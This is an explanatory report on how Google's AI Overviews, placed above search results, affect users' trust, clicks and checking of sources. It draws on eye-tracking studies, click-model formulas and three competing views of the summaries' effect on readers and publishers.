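# How placing AI answers above search results affects user trust and source checking

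## What AI answers above search results are, and how trust and checking are measured

An AI answer is a machine-written reply that a search engine shows above its list of links or in place of the list. The one most people see is Google's AI Overview, a summary usually shown at the top of the results page. Google added AI Overviews to ordinary search in the United States in May 2024 and has since extended them to most of the world. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a company figure from July 2025 of more than 2 billion users.

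The debate over these summaries is about whether readers still visit other websites, how much they believe the summaries, and whether they check them. Evidence about one of these is often treated as evidence about another. For instance, a fall in clicks may mean that people have stopped checking, or only that they no longer need to open a page to learn a cinema's closing time.

### The results page before and after

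The older results page consists mainly of organic results, the unpaid links that the search engine ranks. Each has a title, an address and a line or two of text from the page. Advertisements, which Google labels "Sponsored", appear above or below them. Over time Google added other boxes. *Beyond Rankings* (2023), a study of how such boxes affect clicks, dates the first of them to 2002 and their heavy use to the mid-2010s. The most relevant here is the featured snippet, a box at the top of the page that quotes a passage from a single web page and links to it. Even before AI answers, someone who wanted one fact could read it there and leave, and critics complained that Google was keeping visitors who would otherwise have gone to the quoted site.

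Unlike a featured snippet, an AI Overview is new text that a language model writes from several pages. Citation links in or beside the text lead to the pages that Google gives as sources. All 7,583 AI Overviews that Xu and colleagues collected in spring 2026 had at least one citation, and the median number was eight.

In spring 2025, a desktop screen showed up to three of those links, with a button for the rest, and a phone might show none until the user tapped "Show more", according to the Pew Research Center study *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026). Longer answers also hide part of their text behind the same button. Google has since reworked the links, so click figures from 2025 describe a page that has partly changed. eWeek's *Google Unveils 5 New AI Search Features* describes a 2026 update with more direct links and fuller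 previews of sources. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Google listed link icons within the text, grouped source cards and expandable carousels among its formats.

Search pages still carry advertisements, some above the AI Overview. Users cannot switch the feature off. The only alternative described on Google's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, is a "Web" filter that shows only text links and that users have to select again after each search. The same page explains how to carry a question from an AI Overview into AI Mode, Google's separate conversational search interface, where the AI answer is the main content and the list of links has almost disappeared.

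### How Google produces the answer

The model uses web pages as well as its training data to answer a query. Google's ordinary ranking system first fetches pages for the query, and extracts from them go to a version of the company's Gemini model. Google calls this method retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. The model may also run several related searches, a step known as query fan-out. In Google's example, a question about a lawn full of weeds leads the model to search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. The model then writes a reply from the results and adds links to pages that support it.

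Some of the search results below an AI answer are also sources the model used to write it. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews were absent from the first page of results for the same query, so about 70% were present. A user who is reassured by a matching extract in the results may therefore be looking at the answer's own source. Comparing the two can expose a misreading of the source, but the user needs an independent page to find an error in the source itself.

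### Where and when AI Overviews arrived

Google first offered AI Overviews as an opt-in experiment. It made them the default in the United States on 15 May 2024 and had extended them to more than 100 countries by early 2025, according to *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026). Nine European countries, including Germany, followed on 26 March 2025. The feature did not reach France until 22 July 2026. Google has given no reason for the delay, but PPC Land's *Google ends France AI Overviews blackout as 68 users flagged the gap* (2026) points to the country's strict rules on paying publishers as a likely factor. On the day of the launch, French publishers complained in GESTE's *Déploiement d'AI Overviews et AI Mode en France* (2026) that they had learned of it at the same time as their readers.

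The uneven timing has given researchers comparison groups. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, for example, compared traffic to English Wikipedia in 2024 with traffic to the German and French editions, most of whose readers did not yet have AI Overviews by default.

*Americans increasingly come across AI summaries in search results* (Eddy, 2026) reports a Pew survey from August 2026 in which 77% of US adults said they come across AI summaries at least sometimes. The share who answered "often" or "extremely often" rose from 45% in 2025 to 59%. Eddy notes that the summaries may have become more common, or people may have become better at noticing them, or both. The survey relies on people's recollections, and 9% were not sure how often they see the summaries.

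### Why estimates of their frequency differ

Studies have found AI Overviews on anywhere from about one in seven searches to nearly two in three, mostly because they counted different sets of searches. Chapekis and colleagues tracked the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and tracked their searches with a browser extension. Xu and colleagues used software to enter 55,393 trending queries into Google over 40 days, without observing any users.

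| Study | Period | What it counted | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | March 2025 | Searches by a representative US panel | 18% |
| Agarwal and Sen | January–February 2026 | Searches by volunteers on desktop Chrome | about 42% |
| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | All trending queries | 13.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | Trending queries phrased as questions | 64.7% |

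The low figure for trending queries reflects the kinds of queries that trend. Just over half concerned sport, where an AI Overview appeared 9.8% of the time. About two in five were two words long, and 3.4% of those produced one. Questions made up less than 8% of the sample. If they had made up half of it, with Google's behaviour otherwise unchanged, the overall rate would have been near 37%, close to what Agarwal and Sen saw among real users. Among questions, those with "how" produced an AI Overview 84.3% of the time, and those with "did" 39.8%. The rate also varied by topic. It was 26.6% for health and 7.5% for politics, and it jumped to 32.1% across the whole sample on 2 April 2026, the day of the Artemis II moon launch.

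The gap between 18% and 42% is harder to explain. Some of it is probably growth, since the two studies were nearly a year apart, but their samples also differ. Agarwal and Sen admitted only people who named Google as their main search engine and had browsed on at least ten of the previous twenty days. The Pew researchers also did not record the results pages that their panelists saw in March. They repeated the searches on 10 and 11 April and noted which ones produced an AI Overview, so some panelists may have seen a summary that no longer appeared in April, or the reverse. PPC Land reports a German estimate of about 20%, but that figure is based on a list of more than 100 million keywords rather than a sample of searches that people made.

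Which searches get AI answers matters more for the later evidence than how often the answers appear on average. Google shows them far more often for long queries and open questions than for names and short phrases. Searches with an AI Overview therefore differ from searches without one even before users see the results, so a simple comparison between them mixes the effect of the summary with the effect of the question.

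### Position bias and automation bias

Two biases could lead people to accept what is at the top of the page. Position bias is the tendency to look at and choose items because they are placed high, regardless of their quality. Researchers had formal models of it long before AI Overviews. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking and judging for oneself. It can lead people to follow a wrong answer or miss something the machine left out.

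An AI Overview can trigger both position bias and automation bias, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. If position bias explains the answer's influence, a paragraph by a human editor in the same spot would have about the same influence, and the AI answer would lose influence further down the page. If automation bias explains it, the AI answer should keep its influence wherever it appears, provided people know a machine wrote it. Xu and colleagues suspect that many do not know. An experimenter can separate the two biases by moving the answer while keeping its label, or by changing the label while leaving the answer in place. Browsing records alone cannot separate them, because the AI answer is nearly always in the best position on Google's page.

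### Trust, reliance and verification

Suppose someone asks Google how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge and reads a number of days in the AI Overview. When asked afterwards, she rates the answer's credibility three out of five, which is her stated trust. Acting on the answer by eating the rice is reliance, whatever she says about trusting it. Comparing the number with the cited page or a food safety agency's site before she eats is verification, or checking.

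Trust ratings, reliance and source checking don't always change together. In this example, the user gave the answer a lukewarm rating but relied on it completely, perhaps because the stakes seemed low or she was hungry. Somebody else might rate the answer highly and still open two other pages out of habit. A drop in checking therefore doesn't necessarily mean that trust has risen. Nor is it a mistake to rely on a correct answer, so researchers have to know how accurate the answers are before they can call reliance misplaced.

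No instrument records all three, and each of the usual ones has its own blind spot.

Eye tracking records where a person looks and for how long. It is the only common measure that can detect a user reading the extracts below an AI answer without opening any of the results. But it cannot show whether the user believed the text or compared it with anything.

Clicks are easier to collect in bulk, and much of the public debate relies on them. The usual measures are the click-through rate, which is the share of times a page or link appears that lead to a click, and the share of zero-click searches, in which the user opens no outside website from the results page. Zero-click searches existed before AI Overviews. *Beyond Rankings* cites an estimate of 25.6% from the marketing firm Semrush, while UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* gives up to 68%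 for the United States in early 2026. These figures come from different firms with different data, so the difference between them is a poor measure of change.

A click log records that a user visited a page, but not why. The user may be checking the answer, reading further, or shopping. Users can also check an answer without clicking. Google's help page advises people to open the supporting links, try other results, and ask the question in several ways, but only the first is sure to produce a click on a citation. A user who reads the extracts of other results leaves no trace, and one who rewords the question leaves a second search, which Chapekis and colleagues classified as "continuing to search Google".

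The researchers counted a click as a citation click only if the next address matched one of the first three cited links, so a visit to the fourth source went into another category. They counted a browsing session as over once the panelist had left the browser for five seconds. Sessions that ended this way include those of people who had their answer and were done, as well as people who switched to another app to ask a friend whether the answer was right.

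A citation click is the closest that browsing data comes to showing verification, since it takes the user to a page cited as a source for the answer. It doesn't show that the user compared the page with the answer, and they may have wanted only the full recipe. Reported rates also use different denominators. The Pew researchers found citation clicks in about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, while Agarwal and Sen, in a later summary of their experiment, reported that they made up about 8% of clicks. Most visits produce no click, so 8% of clicks is a smaller share of visits, and citation clicks are rare by either measure.

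Survey ratings measure stated trust only if the question asks about trust. Before their experiment, Agarwal and Sen asked participants how much they trusted AI-generated information online, which is a general attitude. Afterwards they asked how easy it had been to find things and how good the results were, which is closer to satisfaction. Neither set of questions shows whether a participant believed a particular answer, and people may describe themselves as more careful than their browsing suggests.

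Task accuracy is the closest measure of reliance. The experimenter sets questions with known answers, makes some of the AI answers wrong, and counts how many participants repeat the errors. Because the experimenter controls the AI answers, this is the only one of the measures that can also show how much accuracy people lose by not checking. However, it is hard to tell whether participants who copied a wrong answer believed it or just wanted to finish and collect the fee. Participants are also answering the experimenter's questions, so they have less reason to scroll down and check than someone looking up her own medicine.

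## Three views of what the AI answer does to its readers

The user who read a number in an AI Overview and then ate her rice opened no other page. The displacement view, common among publishers and some economists, is that the answer did harm by replacing a visit to another page, where she might have caught a mistake. Google's position, the service view, is that the answer saved her a minute. The conditional view, held by many researchers of search and human-computer interaction, is that it is too early to judge, because the effect depends on how far she already trusted such answers, what else the page showed her, and whether she would also have relied on the answer alone for a question about a child's medicine.

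### The displacement view

People read what is at the top of the page. If it answers their question, they have no reason to open a source. Without the source, they can't see whether the answer matches it, so any errors in the answer go uncorrected.

Economists have provided much of the support for the first half of this argument. Agarwal and Sen conclude from their experiment that AI answers can substitute for visits to outside sites, and they attribute the lost visits to searches where the AI Overview is at the very top. Website owners describe the same loss. Steve Huffman, chief executive of the discussion site Reddit, argues that the summaries reduce people's need to visit websites and fail to deliver value to publishers (Kanchwala, 2026, *'AI Overviews Hurting The Web Ecosystem'*).

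Courtney Radsch, in *No Cure Without Evidence?* (2026), calls the result a transfer of value. Radsch directs a media research centre at the Open Markets Institute, a Washington group that campaigns against monopoly power. In Radsch's account, Google keeps users' attention and sells it to advertisers, publishers lose visits that would have brought them advertising income and subscribers, and users get nothing measurable in exchange. Publishers can't refuse because they can't afford to leave Google's index, and citation links won't make up for the lost visits because so few readers follow them. Letting individual publishers withdraw their pages from AI answers, an idea the UK's competition regulator has taken up, wouldn't help much either. Agarwal and Sen point out that a publisher who withdraws still has an AI answer above its link.

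Radsch's complaint is about traffic and money, so it would stand even if every AI answer were correct. Licence fees could replace part of the lost income without changing anything for the reader. Others, notably Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) in *The Rise of AI Search*, are concerned with readers' judgment. Aral and colleagues describe a change from navigation, in which people choose from a list of sources, to synthesis, in which they read one answer. A list can reveal a disagreement even to someone who opens nothing, since one extract may give three days as the limit for storing cooked rice and the next may give five. A single paragraph would hide that disagreement unless the model included it. They found less variety in AI answers than in ordinary results in every category of information, and they warn that AI search could "collapse scrutiny".

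Research on chatbots gives this some support. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports hover and click rates for references below 25% on every system, even though user satisfaction was high. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees trusted AI output without checking it.

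The publishers' loss may eventually hurt readers too. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan note that lower traffic could weaken the incentive to create and maintain the pages on which AI answers depend. The answers that save readers time today may therefore get worse in a few years.

The argument is weakest where it treats visiting a page as checking its claims. Before 2024 many people opened the top result, believed it and left. They may have noticed who wrote the page and when, which has some value, but they didn't compare it with other sources. An AI answer can only displace checking that people used to do, and a count of lost visits doesn't measure how much checking they did.

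### The service view

Google's account starts with why people open a page. Some want to read it, while others want one fact and get nothing else from the visit. Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, has made this case repeatedly. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, Reid (2025) says people may look up the date of the next full moon without clicking further, as they already did with sports scores. In a November 2026 interview that appears in Schwartz (2026), *Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI*, she says a page built to tell people the time zone in Japan has little use left, but someone who used to spend an hour a week on fashion blogs still wants to hear from other people.

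In a podcast interview covered in Search Engine Land's *Google's Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*, Reid calls the lost visits "bounce" clicks, where the user opens the page, sees the fact and goes straight back. Reid argues that a person who meant to read an article for five minutes still wants to.

On this view, people also ask more when asking takes less effort. PPC Land quotes Reid on the questions people don't pursue because they expect an answer to take too much time or trouble. More searches and more links on each page give websites more chances to attract visitors, and the people who still click stay longer because they want something the summary didn't give them. If all of this holds, readers waste less time and publishers lose only visits that were worth little to them.

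Google has backed the argument with figures of its own:

- At the US launch in May 2024, the company claimed in *Generative AI in Search* that links in AI Overviews got more clicks than the same pages would have had as ordinary listings.
- A year later, in Google's *AI in Search*, it reported that AI Overviews had raised usage by over 10% in its biggest markets, such as the United States and India, for the types of query that show them.
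- In August 2025 Reid described total organic clicks as "relatively stable" over the year, with slightly more "quality clicks", meaning those where the user doesn't quickly click back.
- In May 2026, in Google's *A new era for AI Search*, the company announced that queries had reached an all-time high in the previous quarter.

The 10% figure comes from an experiment described in Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews expand to more users*. Google followed two groups over time, showed AI Overviews to only one, and compared how many queries of the relevant kind each group made. This is a sound way to establish a cause, but it doesn't explain why people searched more. Some may have thought of new questions, while others may have reworded the old one because they found the answer unsatisfactory or doubted it. Agarwal and Sen found no change in how often people searched, although their experiment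 lasted two weeks and Google says the growth builds over time.

Stable clicks and growing searches also imply a lower click-through rate. If searches rise by 10% and clicks stay level, clicks per search fall by about 9%. Google can therefore be right that total traffic has held up while its critics are right that the average search sends fewer people to other sites. Reid gave no numbers, so it is hard to judge how stable the total was. Pixel Envy's *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great* criticizes the post for not explaining what "relatively stable" means. A comparison with August 2024 also starts three months after AI Overviews became the default in the United States, so it misses any loss in those months.

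Average click quality can rise without anyone reading more. If 40 of 100 clicks end in a quick return to Google and the AI answer removes 30 of those, quality clicks rise from 60% to 86% of the total, but there are still only 60 of them. Reid's stronger claim is that the number of quality clicks rose slightly, which the removal of short visits can't explain. Outside researchers have since tested whether visitors are more engaged.

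A reader who opens a citation link to confirm one number, finds it and goes straight back has done what Google advises on its own help page, but the click counts as a poor one under Google's definition.

Economists can put the case for the service view in a more general form: a visit saved is a gain if the answer is right. Suppose a visit takes a minute, one AI answer in twenty is wrong, and opening the source would expose half of the errors. The visit then prevents a mistake one time in forty, so as a check it is worth making only if the mistake would cost the reader more than forty minutes' worth of trouble. In general, checking pays when

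p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d the chance that a visit would expose the error, L the loss from acting on it, and c the cost of the visit. The date of the next full moon rarely passes this test, and a drug dose nearly always does. Aral and colleagues cite two randomised experiments that fit the pattern. AI search tools halved the time people spent on a task, with accuracy similar to that of ordinary search when the model was right, but people relied on them too much when it was wrong.

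The calculation leaves out the publisher's lost income, which does not affect the reader at the time. It also assumes that readers have some idea of p, but they see only a fluent paragraph that looks much the same whether it is right or wrong.

That makes Google's claims about accuracy important. Soon after launch, some AI Overviews included advice to eat rocks and to put glue on pizza. Google responded in a post, *AI Overviews* (2024), that they were as accurate as featured snippets in its tests and that the odd answers generally came from uncommon queries. The web had almost nothing serious about eating rocks, so the system used a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. A reader who opened that source would have found the same claim. Google also reported policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million queries with an AI Overview, but its content policies cover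 harmful and obscene material, so an ordinary factual mistake may not count as a violation.

Reid adds that Google doesn't show an AI Overview when it doesn't expect a good one. Outsiders can see only the effects of that threshold. Aral and colleagues ran the same queries in 2024 and 2025, and the share of Covid queries that got an AI Overview rose from 1% to 66%. Half of the Covid answers had no references, compared with 8% of answers on other subjects.

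### The conditional view

Researchers who hold the conditional view doubt that top placement has a single effect. People already have opinions about AI, and many are wary of it. They decide for each question whether an answer is worth checking, and citations, labels and other cues raise or lower their trust. If so, an average across all searches mixes people who accept everything with people who would have checked anyway.

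The evidence for wariness comes from Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*. They showed Americans identical information presented as either AI-generated or traditional search results, and participants trusted the AI version less. Republicans, people with degrees and frequent users of AI trusted it more than others did.

In a survey in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of respondents said that high-stakes subjects prompt them to double-check AI answers. This suggests that some people weigh L, the loss from a mistake, though about six in ten did not give high stakes as a reason to check. A larger share of respondents, 52.2%, said they check before passing information on to others.

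Readers' prior trust may affect whether they check an AI answer more than the question does. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment with a chatbot, existing trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of whether participants checked its answers, and those with more trust checked less. Participants who knew more about chatbots checked no more often than the others, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong.

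The conditional view credits readers with some judgment, but the cues they respond to may have little to do with accuracy. Li and Aral found that references raised trust just as much when the links were broken or invented. A wary reader who looks for sources can therefore end up trusting a wrong answer because it has them. Aral and Li also worked on the warning about collapsing scrutiny, which is consistent with their trust experiment because cues can change what people believe even if hardly anyone follows the links.

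Much of this evidence comes from surveys or from studies of chatbots, which people open because they want an AI answer. Search users get one without asking for it, with other sources directly below. Li and Aral used text from AI Overviews, but they asked people to rate it, which probably made them read it more critically than they would at home. In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) put AI answers on realistic results pages and asked whether people are giving up on traditional links in general or only for some kinds of task.

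### Where the views part

Google's public statements are mostly about clicks and satisfaction. The service view's predictions about trust and source checking in this table follow from Google's reasoning, but Google has not necessarily endorsed them.

| Disputed point | Displacement view | Service view | Conditional view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the AI answer cause the fall in visits? | Yes, including visits by people who would have read the page | Only for quick facts; new searches make up for the loss | Yes for some questions, hardly at all for others |
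| Is it placement or content? | Largely placement: the loss is greatest above all the links | Content: people stop once they have the fact | Both, in a mix that varies with the question |
| Does top placement raise trust? | Yes | Trust comes from experience of good answers | Not much; labels, citations and prior trust matter more |
| Do fewer visits mean less checking? | Yes | Mostly no, since few of the lost visits were checks | Only if people also skip visits when stakes are high |
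| Are the answers accurate enough to leave unchecked? | No | Yes for most common questions | For some topics, but readers can't easily tell which |
| Can design restore checking? | Not with links alone, while a full answer stays on top | Better links and previews help those who want more | Yes, but some cues raise trust without more checking |

The argument over cause is partly about method. When Pew reported fewer clicks on pages with an AI summary, Google told PPC Land that the study had "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". The objection has some force because searches with an AI summary differ so much from those without one, but an experiment can avoid this problem by hiding the AI Overview from randomly chosen users. Google's account gains support if nearly all the visits that return are short, but loses support if people also go back to reading long articles. Economists had a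 similar argument about whether news aggregators replace visits to publishers or help readers discover them.

Moving the same answer down the page would test whether people stop searching because of where the answer appears or because of what it says. The result would matter to regulators as well as researchers. If people stop because the answer gives them the information they wanted, moving it down would annoy them and send few extra visitors to publishers.

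A reader can doubt an AI answer and still look no further, so evidence that people distrust AI answers doesn't refute the displacement view's claim that the answers replace visits. It does count against the narrower claim that people stop looking because the top position makes an answer more credible.

The displacement and service views both predict that many of the same clicks will disappear. Google counts a ten-second visit as a bounce, but a critic could count it as a source check, and browsing records can't show which it was.

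Even if both sides agreed on an accuracy rate, they would still disagree about whether it was good enough. A reader who skips a one-minute visit to a source may be acting sensibly, given how likely the answer is to be right. But AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users by June 2026, according to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, so even a small error rate affects many people. The mistakes may also be less varied than before, because readers who picked different links could be wrong in different ways, and some of them would have been right.

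Proposals for changing the page differ less than the theories do. Google has already reworked its citation links. Agarwal and Sen want much more prominent links and think any remedy has to take the answer's position into account. Aral and colleagues propose linking every significant claim to the passage that supports it and marking claims that are uncertain or disputed.

The conditional view gives reasons to test such changes before relying on them. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people given an explanation written by a language model relied more on the AI's answers, although another aid made them rely less. Li and Aral found that highlighting the model's confidence lowered trust even where confidence was high, so marks of this kind might make readers distrust correct answers too. Checking also takes time, and saving time is much of what Google offers. In *Our approach to website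 controls for Search AI features*, the company says it wants to protect Search's helpfulness "for people who want information quickly".

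## How position on the page steers attention and clicks

People click the first link on a results page more than any other. Search engines try to put the best link first, so people may be choosing it for its quality or for its position. An AI answer raises the same question, because it appears at the top of the page and also contains the information the user asked for. In the mid-2000s, researchers separated the effects of position and quality on ordinary results pages by secretly changing the order of the links.

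### Swapping and reversing the results

*Eye-Tracking Analysis of User Behavior in WWW Search* (Granka, Joachims and Gay, 2004) reported on American students who answered ten questions using Google while a camera tracked their eyes. The camera recorded fixations, which are pauses of about a quarter of a second when the eye takes in what it is resting on. The students took 7.8 seconds on average to choose a link. They looked at the first and second links for almost the same time but clicked the first far more often. They looked much less at links from the third on. The sixth to tenth links each got about the same small amount of attention, probably because students had to scroll to see them. Only one student clicked the seventh link, which was often just below the bottom of the screen.

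These students passed over the second link even though they had seen it, either because it was worse than the first or because its lower place counted against it. To find out which, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, passed a new group of students' Google results through a server that could reorder them. Some students saw Google's own order, some saw the top two links swapped, and some saw all the links in reverse. None of them suspected any manipulation. Judges who had not taken part then compared the links for relevance, using their titles and extracts.

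If students chose links only by quality, they would click the better of the top two about as often when it was second as when it was first. This table shows the number of searches in which a student clicked exactly one of the two.

| Judges' verdict | Google's order: clicks on first / second link | Top two swapped: clicks on first / second link |
|---|---|---|
| First link better | 19 / 1 | 15 / 1 |
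| Second link better | 5 / 2 | 10 / 7 |
| No difference | 9 / 1 | 11 / 3 |

In Google's own order, users clicked the better link 19 times out of 20 when it was first, but only 2 times out of 7 when it was second. When the top two links were swapped and the judges saw no difference between them, users still clicked the top one 11 times out of 14. That link was Google's second choice, so the result can't be explained by some merit in Google's first link that the judges missed. Quality did have an effect, since a better link in second place on the swapped pages got 7 clicks to the top link's 10.

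The two groups had only 11 students with usable eye data, and each student made several searches, so a few students who habitually clicked the top link could account for much of the pattern. The significance test treated every click as independent.

The reversed pages give a rough idea of how far people will go to find a better link. Students who saw Google's order clicked at rank 2.7 on average. On the reversed pages, the average would have stayed at 2.7 if students had chosen only by position, and would have been about 8.3 if they had followed the same links to their new positions. The actual average was 4.0, roughly a quarter of the way from 2.7 to 8.3. Students who saw the reversed pages looked at more links than those who saw Google's order but clicked less often, 0.64 times per query instead of 0.80. They also clicked less relevant links, which suggests that people compare a link with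 its neighbours more than with a fixed standard.

Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007), in *In Google we trust*, drew a stronger conclusion from the same three arrangements. They found that students favoured higher links even when the extracts were less relevant, and attributed this to trust in Google's ranking. Students who got a degraded ranking examined it more carefully but were still less successful at the tasks. This paper and the 2005 one share five authors, so they don't independently confirm each other.

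*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, a German replication by Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, found a larger role for relevance. The study tested 25 students in April 2016. Google's top link got about 80% of first clicks in its normal place, about 55% when the researchers moved it to second place, and about 50% when they reversed the order of the results, which put it tenth. Students spent 38 seconds on the reversed page, compared with 17 seconds on the normal one. In the statistical analysis, a link's position affected where students looked more than its relevance did, but relevance had by far the larger effect on what they clicked.

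The students rated relevance themselves after each search. Some may have given a link a high rating because they had just chosen it, which would make relevance look more influential than it was. The 50% figure for a link in tenth place doesn't depend on those ratings, but the tasks may have raised it. Half the tasks asked for a particular page, such as a zoo's homepage, which is easy to recognise anywhere in a list. Most of the students were also taking library and information courses, so they probably knew more about searching than most people.

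### The examination model and trust bias

Search engines learn from clicks, so their engineers need to know how many clicks a link owes to its place. The usual starting point is the examination model, also called the position-based model. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) gives it in this form:

P(click) = P(examined at rank k) × P(relevant)

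The chance that a user looks at a link depends only on its rank. Once she has looked, the chance that she clicks depends only on whether the link suits her query. Users can therefore miss a good link because of its rank, but a high rank doesn't make a bad link look better. *Unifying Online and Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2020) adds the extreme case in which nobody looks below a certain rank, so even a perfect link there gets no clicks.

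The swapped pages don't fit this model well. Students looked at the top two links about equally, and the judges rated many pairs as equal, but the top link still won. Aman Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, therefore added trust bias, the tendency to judge a link more kindly because it is near the top. (This is a different Agarwal from the economist who ran the AI Overview experiment with Sen.) Their model separates a link's real relevance from the relevance that the user perceives. If r is the chance that the link is relevant, it can be written as

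P(click) = P(examined at rank k) × [a × r + b × (1 − r)]

where a is the chance that a user who examines a relevant link sees that it is relevant, and b is the chance that she mistakes an irrelevant one for relevant. Both can vary with rank. Trust bias makes b higher near the top, so even a useless link gets some clicks there. If a is 1 and b is 0 at every rank, the formula turns back into the examination model.

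Agarwal and colleagues tested the model on three datasets of people searching their own emails and stored files, and it predicted clicks better than the examination model. The tests are good evidence that trust bias exists, but they don't show how large it is on Google, where people often don't know what the right result looks like, as they usually do when looking for an old email.

"Trust" here means trust in the search engine's ability to find a useful page, which researchers infer from clicks. A person can click the top link for that reason and still disbelieve what the page says. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) describes two possible motives for choosing high-ranked links. People may want to save effort by taking the first adequate result, or they may read a high rank as a sign of the source's expertise. Both motives produce the same clicks, but when the top item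 is an AI answer, a user who is saving effort might check it if checking were easy, while one who takes the top position as an endorsement may see no need to.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the parts of the model combine. Suppose 100 people ask how long cooked rice keeps, and a food safety page would suit 60 of them. The page is the top result, and 90% of the searchers examine its link. Under the examination model, the link gets 0.9 × 0.6 × 100 = 54 clicks. With trust bias added, everyone the page would suit still recognises this, but half of the others also think it is relevant because it is first. The link then gets 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) × 100 = 72 clicks.

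Next, Google puts a box above the link. Only 40% of searchers still examine the link. Of those who examine it but wouldn't find it suitable, only a tenth now mistake it for relevant. If the box is unrelated to rice, the link gets 0.4 × (0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) × 100, or about 26 clicks. If the box is an AI answer that gives half of those 26 people everything they wanted, 13 clicks remain.

| What is above the link | Searchers who examine it | Of those, share who think it relevant | Clicks per 100 searches |
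|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 80% | 72 |
| A box of no use to the searcher | 40% | 64% | 26 |
| An AI answer that satisfies half of the remaining clickers | 40% | 64% | 13 |

The page's owner sees only that clicks fell from 72 to 13. In this example, most of the loss comes from the link's lower position, as the displacement view would expect, but the answer's content would be the main cause if the answer were more satisfying and examination fell less. The example also assumes that a link loses its trust bonus when something appears above it. It may keep the bonus, because it is still the first link and users may still regard it as Google's best choice. If it kept the whole bonus, it would get 32 clicks below the useless box instead of 26.

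### Where people look when an AI answer comes first

The most detailed gaze data for AI Overviews come from Allawati and colleagues, who tested 36 people in a laboratory in Melbourne in November and December 2025. The participants were mostly under 29, and all had at least a bachelor's degree. Each did ten tasks. In one, they imagined being a charity donor who worried about giving too little and wanted to know how much the average American donates. The researchers left out health, medicine and politics to avoid causing discomfort.

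For each task, participants read the scenario and clicked a link that ran a prewritten query. They then saw a copy of a Google results page that the researchers had saved in January 2025, with an AI Overview above ten links. Participants could open the links and take as long as they liked, but they couldn't reword the query.

Participants looked at the AI Overview for 27.3 seconds on average and at all ten links together for 14.8 seconds. The links had 2.8 times as many words, so the relative difference per word was much larger, at 170 milliseconds for the AI Overview and 34 for the links.

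The 34 milliseconds per word is an average over ten links, most of which people barely looked at. The first link got 99.5 milliseconds per word and the second got 70. The AI Overview got 170, which is five times the average for the ten links but only about 70% more than the link directly below it. People usually need about 250 milliseconds to read a word silently, so participants seem to have skimmed the AI Overview or stopped partway through.

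Growth Memo's 2025 trade study, *The first-ever UX Study of Google’s AI Overviews*, reports that seven in ten searchers never read past the first third of the answer. The study followed 70 people through eight tasks, according to PPC Land's *Most users only read top third of Google AI Overviews* (2025). Position therefore seems to affect reading within the answer as well as on the page around it. The "Show more" button on longer answers probably adds to the effect. Only a minority of readers may see a warning or exception near the end of an answer.

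Participants in the Melbourne study treated the links below the AI Overview much as earlier searchers had treated search results. They looked at the first link soonest and longest, and clicks fell steadily with rank. Their gaze was still concentrated at the top left of the page, a pattern researchers had described on older results pages as the "golden triangle", but the AI Overview now occupied that corner.

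The type of task made some difference. An independent helper had labelled each task by the thinking it required. On tasks that asked people to retrieve a fact, participants spent 32.9 seconds on the AI Overview and 13.5 on the links. On tasks that asked them to understand something, they spent 25.9 and 18.5 seconds, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. This fits the conditional view, since people seem to have used the links more when they needed more than a fact. But on tasks that required analysis, supposedly the hardest kind, they spent 26.0 and 14.1 seconds, so people did not consistently spend more time on the links as tasks got harder. The number of tasks also differed between types, and the researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory.

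### Comparison with older results pages

Allawati and colleagues had no group that saw the same pages without an AI Overview. They compared their figures with a 2020 experiment by Wu and colleagues, *Providing Direct Answers in Search Results*, in which people saw either a plain list of links or a list with a short direct answer above it. The table shows what share of total fixation time went to each part of the page.

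| Part of the page | Links only (Wu and colleagues) | Direct answer above links (Wu and colleagues) | AI Overview above links (Allawati and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | none | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| First link | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Second link | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Third link | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Fourth link | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Fifth link | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The first link's share fell from 0.31 on the plain page to 0.20 below a direct answer and 0.09 below an AI Overview. Allawati and colleagues suggest that the AI Overview in effect moves the first link down to fourth or fifth place, since links at those ranks got 0.11 and 0.07 on the plain page.

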